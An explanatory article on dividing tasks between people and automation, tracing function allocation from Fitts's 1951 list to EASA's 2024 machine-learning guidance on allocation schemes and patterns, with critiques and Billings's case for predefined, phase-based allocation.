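# Allocation schemes and allocation patterns in human-automation task sharing

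## How tasks are divided between people and automation

Function allocation is the decision about which tasks people do and which machines do. Any system in which people work alongside automation involves this decision, whether it is an airliner, a nuclear control room or a car with cruise control. A task here is a discrete, complete activity that contributes to a goal, such as holding an altitude or closing a valve. Psychologists and engineers have studied function allocation since the early 1950s, at first mainly for aviation. For about twenty years they treated it as a decision the designer makes once. Since the 1970s researchers have also asked whether the division should change while the system is running, and who should change it.

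The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) document *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) uses "allocation scheme" for the tasks that may go to either people or automation, and "allocation pattern" for the tasks that the automation holds at a given moment. When an airliner is in cruise, for example, the autopilot holds the altitude and the pilot handles the radio. Holding the altitude is part of the allocation scheme because either can do it. The pilot adds it to the allocation pattern by switching the autopilot on, and removes it by disconnecting the autopilot and flying by hand. The radio is in neither the scheme nor the pattern. The manufacturer's engineers built an autopilot that cannot talk to a controller, so the pilot keeps that task however busy the cockpit gets.

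### Fitts's list and the fixed division

In 1950 a group of ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University began work on a research plan for the American board that was developing future air traffic control equipment. To decide what research the board needed, they first had to work out what future controllers would do. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) therefore compared the abilities of people and machines in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. They concluded that people were better at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling the relevant item from a large long-term memory, reasoning from cases to a general rule, and exercising judgement. The machines of the day were better at responding fast and with force, doing routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation,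 and doing many things at once.

Some of these entries were based on measurements. The human eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. In another experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then showed them their instruments and told them to level the aircraft. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin moving the controls, and an autopilot would have reacted much sooner. The group admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion. It also qualified the whole comparison by noting that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would later build.

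People who read only the list miss the same chapter's warning about a possible future system that would be fully automatic, with a person standing by to take over if it failed. Fitts and his colleagues thought this a poor use of people, who become bored and inattentive when they have little to do, and who cannot make sensible decisions in an emergency if they have not been following the traffic. They proposed instead that machines monitor people and block their dangerous mistakes. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, expected disagreement on this point and wrote in the foreword that research could settle it.

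The Fitts list became the founding text of the field. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, count eleven statements in it and note that researchers were still citing them sixty years later. Its content is now less accurate. A systematic review written with nuclear plants in mind, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role of Automation* (2025), finds that automation has overcome many of its old limits and now matches or beats people at some tasks that once seemed uniquely human. If people and automation can both do more of the tasks well, comparing their strengths will settle fewer allocations.

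Comparing strengths was in any case only one way of dividing the work. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, takes over a classification by the engineer William Rouse that has three traditional strategies:

- Comparison allocation gives each task to whichever side does it better. This is the strategy that Fitts's list serves.
- Leftover allocation automates everything that engineers know how to automate, and people get what remains.
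- Economic allocation automates a task only when doing so costs less than paying a person to do it.

Comparison allocation might well give altitude-holding to the autopilot because it is steadier than a pilot, leftover allocation because it exists, and economic allocation because it is cheap. The reason matters to the person left with the other tasks. Leftover and economic allocation take no account of how people work, and Inagaki points out that operators (the people who work with the automation and oversee it, such as pilots, controllers and drivers) may be unsure whether they or the automation are responsible for something. Comparison allocation does consider the operator, but its critics object that Fitts's list is too general and contains no quantities, and that applying it properly would require data for the particular context, which mostly do not exist.

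Inagaki's main complaint about all three strategies is that they produce a static allocation, in which whoever receives a task keeps it at all times. A person who outperforms the machine in the first hour may not do so in the tenth, or when there are only seconds to act. In airline flying, for example, pilots usually steer the aircraft both laterally and vertically during take-off. In the climb they may leave vertical control to the automation, in cruise they often hand over both, and during descent they may take one of them back. A designer who had to fix the division for the whole flight could automate lateral control, vertical control, both or neither, and none of these options is practical.

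### Letting the division change

The idea of moving tasks between people and automation during operation came from a 1974 US Air Force project at the University of Illinois that applied artificial intelligence to the cockpit. By Rouse's account, as Inagaki relays it, the investigators at first concentrated on getting the technology to work and gave little thought to how pilots would deal with it. They then found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. Fitts's list could not settle who should do the task, since both could do it acceptably. Rouse asked why such a task should belong permanently to one of them, and in 1977 he proposed shifting tasks between operator and machine from moment to moment to keep the operator's workload near an optimal level. A later American military programme, the Pilot's Associate, pursued the idea with a set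 of cooperating software systems for the cockpit. It exposed many gaps in the technology, and Rouse concluded that designing such an aid requires a thorough understanding of everything else the crew is doing.

Inagaki uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's terms to distinguish two ways that people and computers work together. In one, sharing of control, the person and the computer work on one function at the same time. Power steering, for example, extends what the driver's arms can do, and a lane-keeping system that adds a little torque to the wheel relieves the driver of some effort. Sharing can also mean splitting a function into parts, as when cruise control manages the speed and the driver steers.

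In trading of control, the person and the automation take turns performing a function. Inagaki describes a crew flying north who have set up an automatic landing on Runway 01. Because of a strong south wind, the controller sends them to Runway 19, which has no equipment for automatic landings. The pilots disconnect the autopilot and fly the approach by hand, over mountains and under time pressure. Trading requires more of the automation than sharing does, because the automation must be able to replace the person completely in that function. Someone must also decide when to hand over the function and to whom. In this example, the wind forced the handover at a very bad time for the pilots.

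EASA's guidance allows only one party, human or automation, to hold a task at a time. This rule fits trading, in which the two take turns doing a task, and it fits cruise control if the designer treats speed and steering as separate tasks. It does not fit power steering or lane-keeping torque, because the driver and the automation both act on the steering at the same time.

A reallocation is any change in the allocation pattern, which means that at least one task passes between operator and automation. The operator starts the reallocation in adaptable automation, while the system starts it in adaptive automation. The crew's decision to disconnect the autopilot for Runway 19 was a reallocation of the first kind. Some combat aircraft carry an adaptive system that sounds a "pull-up" warning when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot does not respond, the system takes control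 and flies the escape manoeuvre. Usage varies in the literature. Inagaki applies "adaptive" to any allocation that changes by set criteria, regardless of who has final authority, and he argues that the computer should have it in some situations.

### Levels of automation

People can do a task by hand, hand it over entirely to a computer, or share it with the computer to some degree. Sheridan and William Verplank put these possibilities on a scale in 1978, and a simplified version with ten levels is still the common reference. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of options, at level 3 a short selection, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, and at each level the person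 is less certain to be told afterwards. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

Inagaki places the collision-avoidance system in airliners at level 4. It calls out "climb, climb, climb", and the pilots fly the manoeuvre unless they are certain the advice is wrong. The ground-avoidance system in combat aircraft is at level 6. Inagaki considers the boundary between levels 5 and 6 the important one, because up to level 5 the automation acts only with the operator's consent.

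One machine can operate at several levels of automation at once. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers choose a level separately for gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A committee of the US National Research Council reasoned similarly about air traffic control, favouring high automation for gathering and analysing information but leaving most decisions to human controllers.

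The level is how much say the operator keeps over a task, and the pattern is the set of tasks assigned to the automation. Either can change without the other.

### What the operator knows and notices

A mode is a state of the automation that determines what it controls and how it responds to input. The same digits can therefore produce very different flight paths in different modes. Inagaki cites the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, in which the pilots wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, a much steeper path. The pilots' displays included clues to the difference.

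Those pilots lacked situation awareness, a term that pilots coined. Caldwell, Nyre-Yu and Hill (2019), in *Advances in Human-Automation Collaboration, Coordination and Dynamic Function Allocation*, give its usual three levels as perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending them, and projecting what they will lead to. A controller with good situation awareness sees two aircraft on the screen, understands that they are converging, and knows that they will be too close in two minutes.

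An operator is out of the loop when automation has done a task for so long that the operator's manual skill, vigilance and grasp of the situation have declined. One example is a pilot who has watched the autopilot for hours and flies clumsily when it suddenly disconnects. Complacency is a related failing in which operators stop checking because they believe, without justification, that all is well. For example, a driver using adaptive cruise control may see another car cut in and not brake, assuming that the system has detected it. If the system is still following the car further ahead, the driver may hit the car that cut in.

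### Certification, and three questions

In aviation, a new division of tasks must be certified before it is used on passenger flights. To certify a system, the applicant shows an authority that it is acceptably safe in stated conditions. The applicant describes how operators will use the system and where it will work, including weather, geography and operating limits. The authority expects more rigorous evidence where a failure would do more harm. For systems that contain machine learning, EASA's guidance is a first outline of what applicants may have to show. EASA asks them to document how tasks are allocated between the operator and the system. The guidance covers only models that have stopped learning by the time of approval.

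A division of tasks that changes during operation is harder to document than a fixed one, and regulators outside aviation have noticed this too. According to the 2025 nuclear review, an evaluation of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance found it adequate for reviewing some aspects of adaptive automation, such as monitoring and failure detection, but insufficient for others, including the conditions that trigger a reallocation and the operator's changing role.

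Whether the pattern should be allowed to change therefore depends on three questions. Can operators predict which tasks are theirs and which are automated, including in the seconds after a reallocation? Can they still oversee the automation and take a task back when it fails? Can an authority approve the system before anyone has seen every pattern it will use?

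## What an allocation scheme is and what an allocation pattern is

EASA defines both terms in its March 2024 guidance, under the heading of human-AI teaming. It first sorts the work into three tiers. A goal is the purpose the operator and the automation are trying to achieve. A high-level task is a cluster of tasks that serves a goal, and EASA wants applicants to describe it at the highest level at which the operator and the automation interact. A task is the smallest unit and must be discrete and complete.

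EASA's example of a goal is "manage flight profile", and one high-level task under it is "descend the aircraft". During the descent, the automation is responsible for speed, so it works the throttle and the airbrakes, and the pilot leaves the throttle alone. The pilot is responsible for attitude (how far the nose points up or down and how far the wings tilt) and for trim, an adjustment that holds the attitude without constant pressure on the controls.

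EASA adds rules for assigning the tasks. A goal may need one or more tasks, and the operator or the automation may hold several tasks at once. The automation may take a task the operator held earlier, but the two may never hold the same task at the same time. The descent example follows these rules, although the pilot and the automation still affect each other's work. When the pilot lowers the nose, the aircraft speeds up, and the automation has to reduce thrust or extend the airbrakes.

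### Altitude in the climb and in cruise

EASA explains the allocation scheme with a hypothetical system that manages an aircraft's altitude. Its tasks could include moving the horizontal control surfaces, extending or retracting the flaps, setting a reference altitude and engaging the autopilot, and setting the thrust. The system may have no access to the aircraft's other functions. These tasks make up its allocation scheme, which EASA calls an "overall envelope".

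In cruise, the system may only monitor and manage speed to maintain altitude. In the initial climb, it may control the flaps, ailerons, thrust, attitude and speed. The pattern differs between the two phases, but the scheme stays the same because the tasks in both patterns come from the same envelope.

The example is less precise than the definitions. EASA's list of altitude tasks does not mention the ailerons, which bank the aircraft, or managing speed, though the "etc." at the end may cover both. A manufacturer would need a complete list, because nobody can check that a pattern stays inside a scheme without knowing everything the scheme contains.

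EASA's 2023 draft of the same guidance used only the term "task allocation pattern", and it divided high-level tasks into sub-tasks without a tier of goals above them. EASA asked applicants to describe the pattern in the concept of operations, the document that explains how people will use the system. In the final version, EASA changed "pattern" to "scheme" in its detailed advice on writing that document, but left "pattern" in the objective that the advice supports. This slip makes little difference to applicants with a predefined pattern, because they can describe both. Applicants with a dynamic pattern can list the tasks that may be reallocated, but cannot say beforehand which of them the automation will perform at a given point in a flight.

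### Levels 2A, 2B and 3

EASA sorts systems that contain machine learning into three levels and splits each level in two. Much of the sorting depends on authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval.

| Level | What the system does | Operator's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the operator gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the operator decide | Full |
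| 2A, cooperation | Carries out actions automatically, under the operator's direction | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts automatically, under the operator's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts automatically; the operator can step in after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no operator involved | Not applicable |

The scheme is fixed at both Level 2A and Level 2B, but the pattern is predefined at Level 2A and dynamic at Level 2B. EASA had not yet written its guidance for Level 3 and did not state whether the scheme stays fixed there.

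At Level 2A, the system helps operators reach their own goal and keeps them informed of what it is doing. EASA illustrates this with an automatic taxiing system from a project with Boeing. After an aircraft lands at Seattle-Tacoma airport and leaves the runway, the system listens to the ground controller's instructions, reads them back over the radio and plans a route to the gate. The crew check the route and activate the system, which then controls the thrust, brakes and nosewheel steering. The crew monitor it and can take over at any time. EASA classifies the system as Level 2A because its task is predefined and the crew and the system do not reassign tasks during the operation.

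At Level 2B the operator and the system pursue a shared goal, keep each other informed about the situation, and can readjust both their strategy and their division of tasks in real time. EASA knew of no compelling example outside research, so it invented Proxima, an imaginary co-pilot for an airliner with a single human pilot. In the scenario, the aircraft is descending towards Frankfurt when its automated flight control system fails, and the pilot has to fly the approach by hand. Proxima monitors the aircraft and the pilot and adapts its help to what it detects. It could take over navigation, talk to air traffic control, lower the landing gear or deal with the failure. EASA presents this as what Level 2B might eventually offer, so Proxima illustrates a dynamic pattern but is not evidence that one would work.

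The two tests for separating Level 2A from Level 2B, authority and the type of pattern, can give different results. The taxiing system has a predefined pattern, which is a feature of Level 2A. But it reads back the controller's instructions without asking the crew first, which gives it a little authority of its own, a feature of Level 2B. The use case classifies it as Level 2A because the system resembles that level in every other respect. However, EASA's general instruction is to assign the highest level that any of a system's functions reaches, and the higher level in case of doubt, so a manufacturer with a similar system could defend either classification.

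The opposite combination is also possible. Suppose a system takes on or gives up individual tasks in flight, but only on the pilot's order, and the pilot directs every decision the system carries out. The pilot then has full authority, as at Level 2A, and the pattern is dynamic, as at Level 2B, a combination that has no row in EASA's classification table.

EASA's levels also differ from the ten-level scale of Sheridan and Verplank, on which one machine can move up and down during operation. An EASA level is a permanent label for the most a system can do. A Level 2B system that keeps the same tasks from gate to gate is still Level 2B.

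### Counting the patterns

Let S be the scheme and P(t) the pattern at time t. Every task in the pattern is also in the scheme, so P(t) is always a subset of S. The operator has the remaining tasks, S minus P(t). S does not depend on t, because the scheme is the same at take-off as at landing. A reallocation happens whenever P(t) changes.

EASA does not use this notation, which assumes that every task always has a holder. EASA forbids two parties from holding a task at once but does not say that somebody must always hold it. In the notation, the operator holds every task that the automation does not. If nobody is moving the flaps in cruise, moving them is still the operator's task because it would be the operator's job if it were needed. The operator also has work outside S, such as the radio in the autopilot example.

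Suppose, for illustration, that the altitude system's scheme consists of only the four tasks that EASA names. Either the automation or the operator does each task, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible patterns. They range from the empty pattern, in which the operator does everything, to the full pattern, in which the automation does everything. The system could switch from any pattern to any of the other 15, which makes 240 possible changes if handing over the thrust and taking it back count separately. Only 64 of these changes move a single task. The rest move two or more at once, and some of them take one task from the operator while giving another back.

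| Illustrative arrangement | Possible patterns | Possible changes |
|---|---|---|
| Four tasks, each free to move | 16 | 240 |
| Four tasks, two of which must move together | 8 | 56 |
| Five tasks, each free to move | 32 | 992 |
| Three flight phases in a fixed order, with a different pattern for each | 3 | 2 |

Each extra task doubles the number of patterns and roughly quadruples the number of changes between them, so ten tasks would give 1,024 patterns and more than a million changes. A rule tied to the flight phase avoids this growth, however many tasks the scheme contains. If the phases are climb, cruise and descent, the crew has two changes to learn, plus a third for abandoning a landing and climbing away again.

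These counts do not measure difficulty. Many of the 16 patterns would make no sense in an aircraft, and EASA does not ask anyone to count them. The totals also depend on how the designer divides the work into tasks. EASA treats "set reference altitude and engage autopilot" as one task, but a designer could just as well treat it as two. Splitting it would increase the number of tasks from four to five and the number of possible changes from 240 to 992, without altering what the aircraft can do.

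Huang, She and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Framework for Human-Machine Function Allocation*, call the question of when to stop splitting work "very tricky". Smaller pieces allow more ways of dividing the work, but every handover adds overhead, and too many interrupt the work. They propose allocating functional units, groups of small operations that go to one performer together. A designer might group operations that always follow each other in a fixed order, or that would add too much overhead if handed over halfway through. In the altitude example, combining two tasks into one unit reduces the number of patterns from 16 to 8.

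Huang and colleagues also describe something close to the scheme and the pattern, but derive it differently. They first discard every allocation that requires more than a person or machine can do, along with any that policy or cost rules out. The remaining allocations form a static set, which further rules narrow during operation to those the situation permits. For instance, if there is too little time for a person to act, the person's suitability for the unit falls to zero. Unlike EASA, which allows only one party per task, Huang and colleagues allow a team of people and machines to perform a unit.

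### Rules, initiators and conditions

A predefined pattern can change during a flight. This is an interpretation of EASA's text, which does not explain what "predefined" permits, but the word refers only to when the pattern is decided. For example, if a manual states that the automation controls thrust in the climb and only monitors speed in cruise, the pattern changes between the two phases, but the designer decided both patterns before take-off.

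The taxiing system supports this reading. When the crew take over, steering and braking are reallocated from the automation to people. EASA still treats the pattern as predefined, presumably because the designers decided in advance what the system does when it is on, and the crew know that they take back all of those tasks when they switch it off.

Rules that depend on live measurements are harder to classify. An engineer could specify before the flight that the automation takes over the radio whenever its estimate of the pilot's workload passes a certain value. The rule is predefined, but the pilot cannot see the estimate and so cannot tell when control of the radio will switch. EASA puts Proxima, which adjusts its support to the workload it detects, at Level 2B. This suggests treating a pattern as predefined if operators can work out what the automation will hold next from the written rule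 and what they can observe themselves. By this test, a rule based on flight phase produces a predefined pattern and a rule based on a hidden workload estimate produces a dynamic one, even though an engineer wrote both in advance.

A dynamic pattern can be adaptable, meaning the human can change it, adaptive, meaning the system can change it, or both. EASA's human factors objectives give the example of a pilot telling the system to handle communication for the rest of the flight. EASA also expects a Level 2B system to be able to adjust the allocation itself. Predefined patterns vary in the same way. The crew start the taxiing system, but the ground-avoidance system in combat aircraft takes control on its own. That system is adaptive, and its pattern is predefined because engineers wrote the trigger for the takeover before the flight.

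People may also confuse the scheme with the operational design domain, a term that EASA adapted from a standard for automated driving. The scheme lists tasks, whereas the operational design domain lists the conditions in which a component that contains machine learning will work properly, such as weather, place or time of day. EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions that apply to the whole system.

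The operational domain limits when the automation should perform a task in the scheme. Suppose a manufacturer has approval for automatic taxiing in dry conditions only, and it begins to snow. Automatic steering to the gate is still in the scheme, because the automation could do it again on a dry day, but it should not be in the pattern while it is snowing. In the Boeing example, the pilots decide whether the conditions suit the system, so they have to know the operational domain as well as the scheme. A pilot who knew only the scheme might hand the steering to the automation in the snow.

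### Whether work divides into discrete tasks

All these definitions depend on a designer being able to list tasks and give each one to a single holder. Critics of function allocation have doubted this for decades. Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that people and machines complement each other, and that it was therefore a mistake to treat them as rivals for the same job.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, made the most direct attack. "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for lists like Fitts's. They reject the assumption that a machine can replace a person in one task while the rest of the work stays the same, which other critics call the substitution myth. They hold that the important effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms what people do and people have to adapt their skills and routines. Instead of asking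 who does what, they would ask how to make people and automation get along.

Their argument applies to the scheme and the pattern. When the automation takes over speed, the notation removes speed from the operator's tasks and leaves the rest unchanged. But a pilot who hands over the throttle during a descent takes on new work that S minus P(t) does not include. The pilot now has to know the automation's target speed, notice if it is wrong, and allow for how the automation will react when the nose goes down.

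Shared control, such as lane-keeping torque, poses a different problem because it breaks EASA's rule of one party per task. A designer could satisfy the rule by describing the work as two tasks, "steering" for the driver and "adding up to a certain torque near the lane markings" for the automation. But the task list would then no longer show that both are turning the same wheel, which is what the driver most needs to understand when they pull in opposite directions.

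EASA's own account of collaboration is also hard to fit to the rule. At Level 2B, it expects the operator and the system to solve problems together. The system proposes alternatives and justifies them, and the operator is free to reject them. If they are choosing an airport to divert to, the choice looks like a single task that both are working on. To satisfy the rule, a designer would have to split it into proposing an airport, checking the proposal and deciding, and assign each part to one party. That may be workable, but when the pilot objects and the system revises its proposal, the work moves back and forth between the parts several times a minute.

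Matthew Johnson and colleagues built a design method around this kind of dependence and published it in 2014 as coactive design. It is based on the idea that people and machines working on one activity rely on each other, sometimes because neither can manage alone and sometimes because help would improve the result. The designer breaks the activity into tasks and the abilities they require, asks who could perform each one and who could assist, and then works out what each party would need from the other. Each party needs to be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it.

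For the descent, such an analysis would record that the automation controls speed and that the pilot can help by announcing a steeper descent before starting it. It would then require a way for the pilot to make that announcement. An allocation pattern would record only that the automation controls speed. Coactive design also begins with a list of tasks, but its description of the work requires more than naming one holder for each task. The objection to EASA's rule of one party per task is therefore stronger than the objection to listing tasks.

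### The work that an allocation creates

De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts's list while acknowledging the extensive criticism of it. They assess it by six criteria for scientific theories, including plausibility, simplicity and generalisability, and conclude that it is an adequate approximation that captures the most important regularity of automation. Their defence suggests that a list of tasks can fairly be judged by whether it is good enough for a particular purpose, even if it leaves out a good deal. It does not establish that work comes in separate pieces, because it is about comparing people with machines.

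EASA's list seems good enough for recording who must work the throttle, but it is a poor guide to how busy the pilot will be. In *Incorporating Automation*, Goodman, Miller and Rusnock modelled people's workload in a tablet game in which a computer could take over some tasks. The simplest method would be to subtract the workload of the tasks the computer takes over. They regard the result as only a first-order model and discuss how to improve it.

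Pritchett, Kim and Feigh (2014) give the more complete reply in *Modeling Human-Automation Function Allocation*. They distinguish taskwork, the functions needed to achieve the goal, from teamwork, the functions needed to coordinate the parties. Allocating taskwork creates teamwork. If the automation controls the speed and the pilot controls the attitude, somebody has to make sure that the two fit together, which nobody had to do when one pilot controlled both. *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation in the Context of Team Dynamics* similarly observes that most existing methods compare the abilities of an individual person and an individual machine, although allocation is fundamentally about teamwork.

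This distinction fixes much of the problem with the notation. Let T(P) be the teamwork that pattern P creates for the operator. The operator's work at time t is then S minus P(t), plus T(P(t)), plus the tasks that only the operator can do. Giving the automation another task reduces the operator's work only if that task is more demanding than the teamwork it adds. For example, a pilot who hands over the radio but has to listen to every exchange to check it may gain very little.

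Teamwork also affects which patterns a designer should allow. *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) requires that each party be able to perform each of its functions individually and all of them together, including teamwork. The scheme deals only with tasks one at a time. A pilot may be able to manage any one of the four altitude tasks, but not a certain three of them while coordinating with the automation on the fourth. Some of the 16 patterns could therefore be unacceptable even though every task in them belongs to the scheme. EASA has no term for the set of patterns a designer permits, which may be much smaller than the set the scheme makes possible.

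*Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies* shows how a designer might identify this extra work before building anything. It describes a simulation project that ran at the Georgia Institute of Technology from 2006 to 2010, with the aerospace engineer Eric Johnson as principal investigator. His team modelled an airliner's arrival and approach under four allocations, from highly automated to mostly manual, and marked the teamwork actions in each. They tested each allocation in a normal descent and in three descents disturbed by a late start, a route change from the controller or an unexpected tailwind. They also varied how the simulated pilot worked and how many tasks the pilot could handle at once, which gave 144 combinations in total.

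The team separately counted the monitoring caused by a mismatch between authority and responsibility. This mismatch occurs when the automation carries out a function but the pilot remains responsible for the result, and so has to watch the automation. EASA keeps the operator accountable for the operation throughout Level 2. On this analysis, every task in a Level 2 pattern therefore leaves the operator some monitoring, whether the pattern is predefined or dynamic. The simulated pilots were computer models, which can show where an allocation creates work but not how real pilots would come to handle it.

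Adding teamwork to the task list answers the criticism that function allocation treats a handover as a simple subtraction. It answers less well the claim that automation changes people's skills and routines, because a designer can list the checks that a new pattern requires but not the habits that crews will develop after a year of using it. Pritchett and her colleagues partly accept this point, saying that many important attributes of an allocation may become visible only in detailed simulation or actual operations. A task list is therefore a reasonable way to record who has which task, provided that the designer includes the teamwork and then watches people use the system.

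### Team design patterns

Some designers describe the tasks and the coordination together in a team design pattern, which is a reusable template for organising a team of people and machines. The template describes the team's structure, what the people and the system must each be able to do, and the expected advantages and disadvantages. Despite the similar name, it is not an allocation pattern, and one template may cover many allocation patterns. A companion template, the interaction design pattern, describes how tasks, information and authority pass between team members in a particular situation.

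Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO developed such templates for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats in *Designing by Degree* (2026). They used a scale of eight levels of automation and started with two templates. In one, the system proposes tasks and the operator selects among them. In the other, the operator sets goals, the system generates and carries out the tasks, and the operator can intervene only once the tasks are under way. Two experts in naval operations tried an interface for each template in a scenario that grew more urgent in three steps, and neither template was clearly better throughout.

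The researchers then combined them into a mixed template, in which the system gathers and interprets information largely by itself but proposes ranked actions for the operator to decide on. It needs no approval for routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the boats clear of one another, but waits for the operator's approval before any action that is critical to safety or could escalate a conflict. Two further experts assessed this version, and the team concluded that a mixture suits real operations best. Four experts are too few to establish that. The researchers also list as a serious drawback that operators may lose track of who is in control when control depends on the kind of action.

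Their interaction design pattern lets the team configure, before a mission, which actions the system may carry out on its own. The team can also "hard-lock" a critical action to human approval, so that nobody can switch it to autonomous execution until the mission is over. In EASA's terms, carrying out a routine manoeuvre without approval is in the scheme, and may enter or leave the pattern during the mission. Carrying out a hard-locked action without approval is outside the scheme for that mission, so no reallocation can allow it, however urgent the situation becomes.

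## The case for settling the pattern in advance

People who want a predefined pattern argue that an operator who oversees automation has to notice when it goes wrong, and can do so only by knowing beforehand what it does when it works. They conclude that designers should write down the division of tasks, manufacturers should test it, and crews should train on it before anyone relies on it in flight.

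Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, set out the principles behind this view. Billings, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, was responding to a complaint from the American airlines' trade association that aviation had no scientifically based philosophy for dividing tasks between pilots and machines. According to the American research organisation MITRE (2021), a 1976 analysis by Edwards had already listed "unclear philosophies" of the human-machine partnership among six problems with aircraft automation.

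### Billings's principles

Billings starts from American regulations, which make the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the flight and give that pilot almost unlimited authority to ensure it. He derives his other principles from this responsibility. Because pilots are responsible, they must be in command, and to command they must be involved, either by flying or by managing the people and machines that fly. To be involved, they must be informed. They must also be able to monitor the automation, because it can fail, so the automation must be predictable. Billings adds that the automation should also monitor the pilots, and that people and machines should each have information about the other's intent.

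The most important point here is that monitoring depends on predictability. Pilots judge the automation by comparing what it does with an idea of its normal behaviour formed through experience. A failure stands out if that behaviour is regular, but may otherwise look like one more variation. Billings thought digital computers made this problem worse because they fail in unexpected ways at unexpected times. He therefore wanted pilots to know the full range of behaviour designers allow, and wrote that "all unpredicted system behavior must be treated as aberrant".

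A system can work correctly and still confuse pilots. Some high-performance aircraft had a device that levelled them off at an altitude the pilot had selected. The aircraft climbed towards that altitude so fast that pilots doubted the device would level them off in time. The pilots tried to slow the climb themselves, which disabled the device. Billings concluded that automation must both be predictable and appear predictable.

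Billings kept the principle in his 1997 book, where he traced the main problems of aviation automation to its complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity.

### Automation that changes its own role

Billings describes adaptability and predictability as opposites, in a sense. People are very adaptable, which makes them hard to predict, and airlines work constantly to make pilots more predictable through training, standard procedures and regular checks. He wanted to limit the adaptability of automation to make it more predictable too. He thought systems that make decisions should probably not adapt at all. A captain can get used to an inexperienced co-pilot who learns on the job, but is likely to have less confidence in a machine whose inner workings are less clear.

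In 1994 Billings and David Woods went further, warning that adaptive automation, at its stage of development at the time, was "a potentially serious threat" to the authority pilots need to fulfil their responsibility for safety. Prinzel, also at NASA, quotes the warning in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (2003). Prinzel takes it as a reason to study adaptive automation carefully, but still thinks the technology might regulate workload and preserve manual skills.

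Billings accepted some changes in flight, such as alerts that the aircraft suppresses during take-off and controls that respond differently at different speeds. He also wanted pilots to be able to hand over functions or take them back according to their workload, skill and fatigue. Pilots who start a reallocation themselves at least know it is happening. His argument is therefore mainly against adaptive automation, and anyone who wants every pattern settled before the flight goes further than he did.

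Some of Billings's evidence nevertheless supports the stricter position. In an incident reported in 1976, a wide-body airliner scraped its tail on landing because the crew had not noticed that the autopilot was still interpreting the pilot's control inputs. Some airlines disabled that autopilot mode on new aircraft to give crews fewer options. Billings also mentions military studies in which strike pilots used only some of the available attack modes and became extremely proficient in those.

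### How a phase table works

Airlines already standardise how the two pilots divide their work. The human factors researcher Earl Wiener wrote in 1989, in a passage Prinzel quotes, that this standardisation had been one of the foundations of cockpit safety. He had observed that automation was blurring the roles of the flying and non-flying pilots. A phase table extends the standard division to the automation by listing the tasks assigned to it in each phase of flight.

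EASA's Level 2A, where the pattern is predefined, suits such a table. The agency describes cooperation at this level as directive, with the operator receiving feedback on how the system is carrying out decisions and actions. EASA does not expect the operator and the system to share situation awareness at this level, and it treats communication as paramount only at Level 2B. This is probably because a crew who already know the pattern need less explanation during the flight.

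The table below applies the idea to EASA's hypothetical altitude system. The climb and cruise columns follow EASA's example, with the reference altitude left to the pilot. The descent column draws on a separate EASA example, in which the automation manages the speed and the pilot manages the attitude, and adds the flaps for illustration. A pilot responsible for the control surfaces may move them by hand or use the aircraft's ordinary autopilot, which is separate from this system.

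| Task | Initial climb | Cruise | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the horizontal control surfaces | Automation | Pilot | Pilot |
| Extend or retract the flaps | Automation | Pilot | Automation |
| Set the reference altitude and engage the autopilot | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
| Set the thrust | Automation | Automation | Automation |

Each column fixes one pattern. The automation has three tasks in the climb, one in cruise and two in the descent, all from the same scheme of four tasks.

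Written procedures then specify what ends each phase and who acts. When the aircraft levels off after the climb, the control surfaces and the flaps pass to the pilot. A procedure could require the automation to announce the change and keep both tasks until the pilot confirms taking them. At the start of the descent, the pilot would hand over the flaps and check on the display that the automation had accepted them. These confirmations keep a task from being left with neither the pilot nor the automation. Billings insists that automation should never create a situation in which "no one is in charge", which he notes is why an autopilot usually gives both visual and audible signals when it disconnects.

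Crews rehearse the changes of pattern in training. A normal flight has two, and an abandoned landing adds a third, the return to the climb pattern. Together, these changes involve only four handovers, each of a single task, so a crew can practise all of them, including what to do if one fails halfway. If all four tasks could be reassigned freely, there would be 240 possible changes, too many to rehearse.

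Once the crew know the table, they can treat a departure from it as a fault. If the flaps start moving in cruise and neither pilot has touched the lever, the crew know something is wrong without having to consider whether the movement was justified. Of the 16 possible patterns, one is correct in cruise and the other 15 indicate a fault or a mistake. If the automation could adopt any of the 16 at any time, the crew could never identify a fault from the pattern alone.

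This check detects only whether the wrong party is doing a task. The automation sets the thrust throughout the flight, so if it sets too little, the pattern still matches the table. It could also stop adjusting the thrust during smooth cruise without any immediate effect on the aircraft. Billings considered such silent failures particularly hazardous and wanted the system to announce them unmistakably. The check also depends on the crew noticing what the automation is doing, and the pilots near Strasbourg did not notice. A phase table therefore needs the feedback that EASA asks for at Level 2A.

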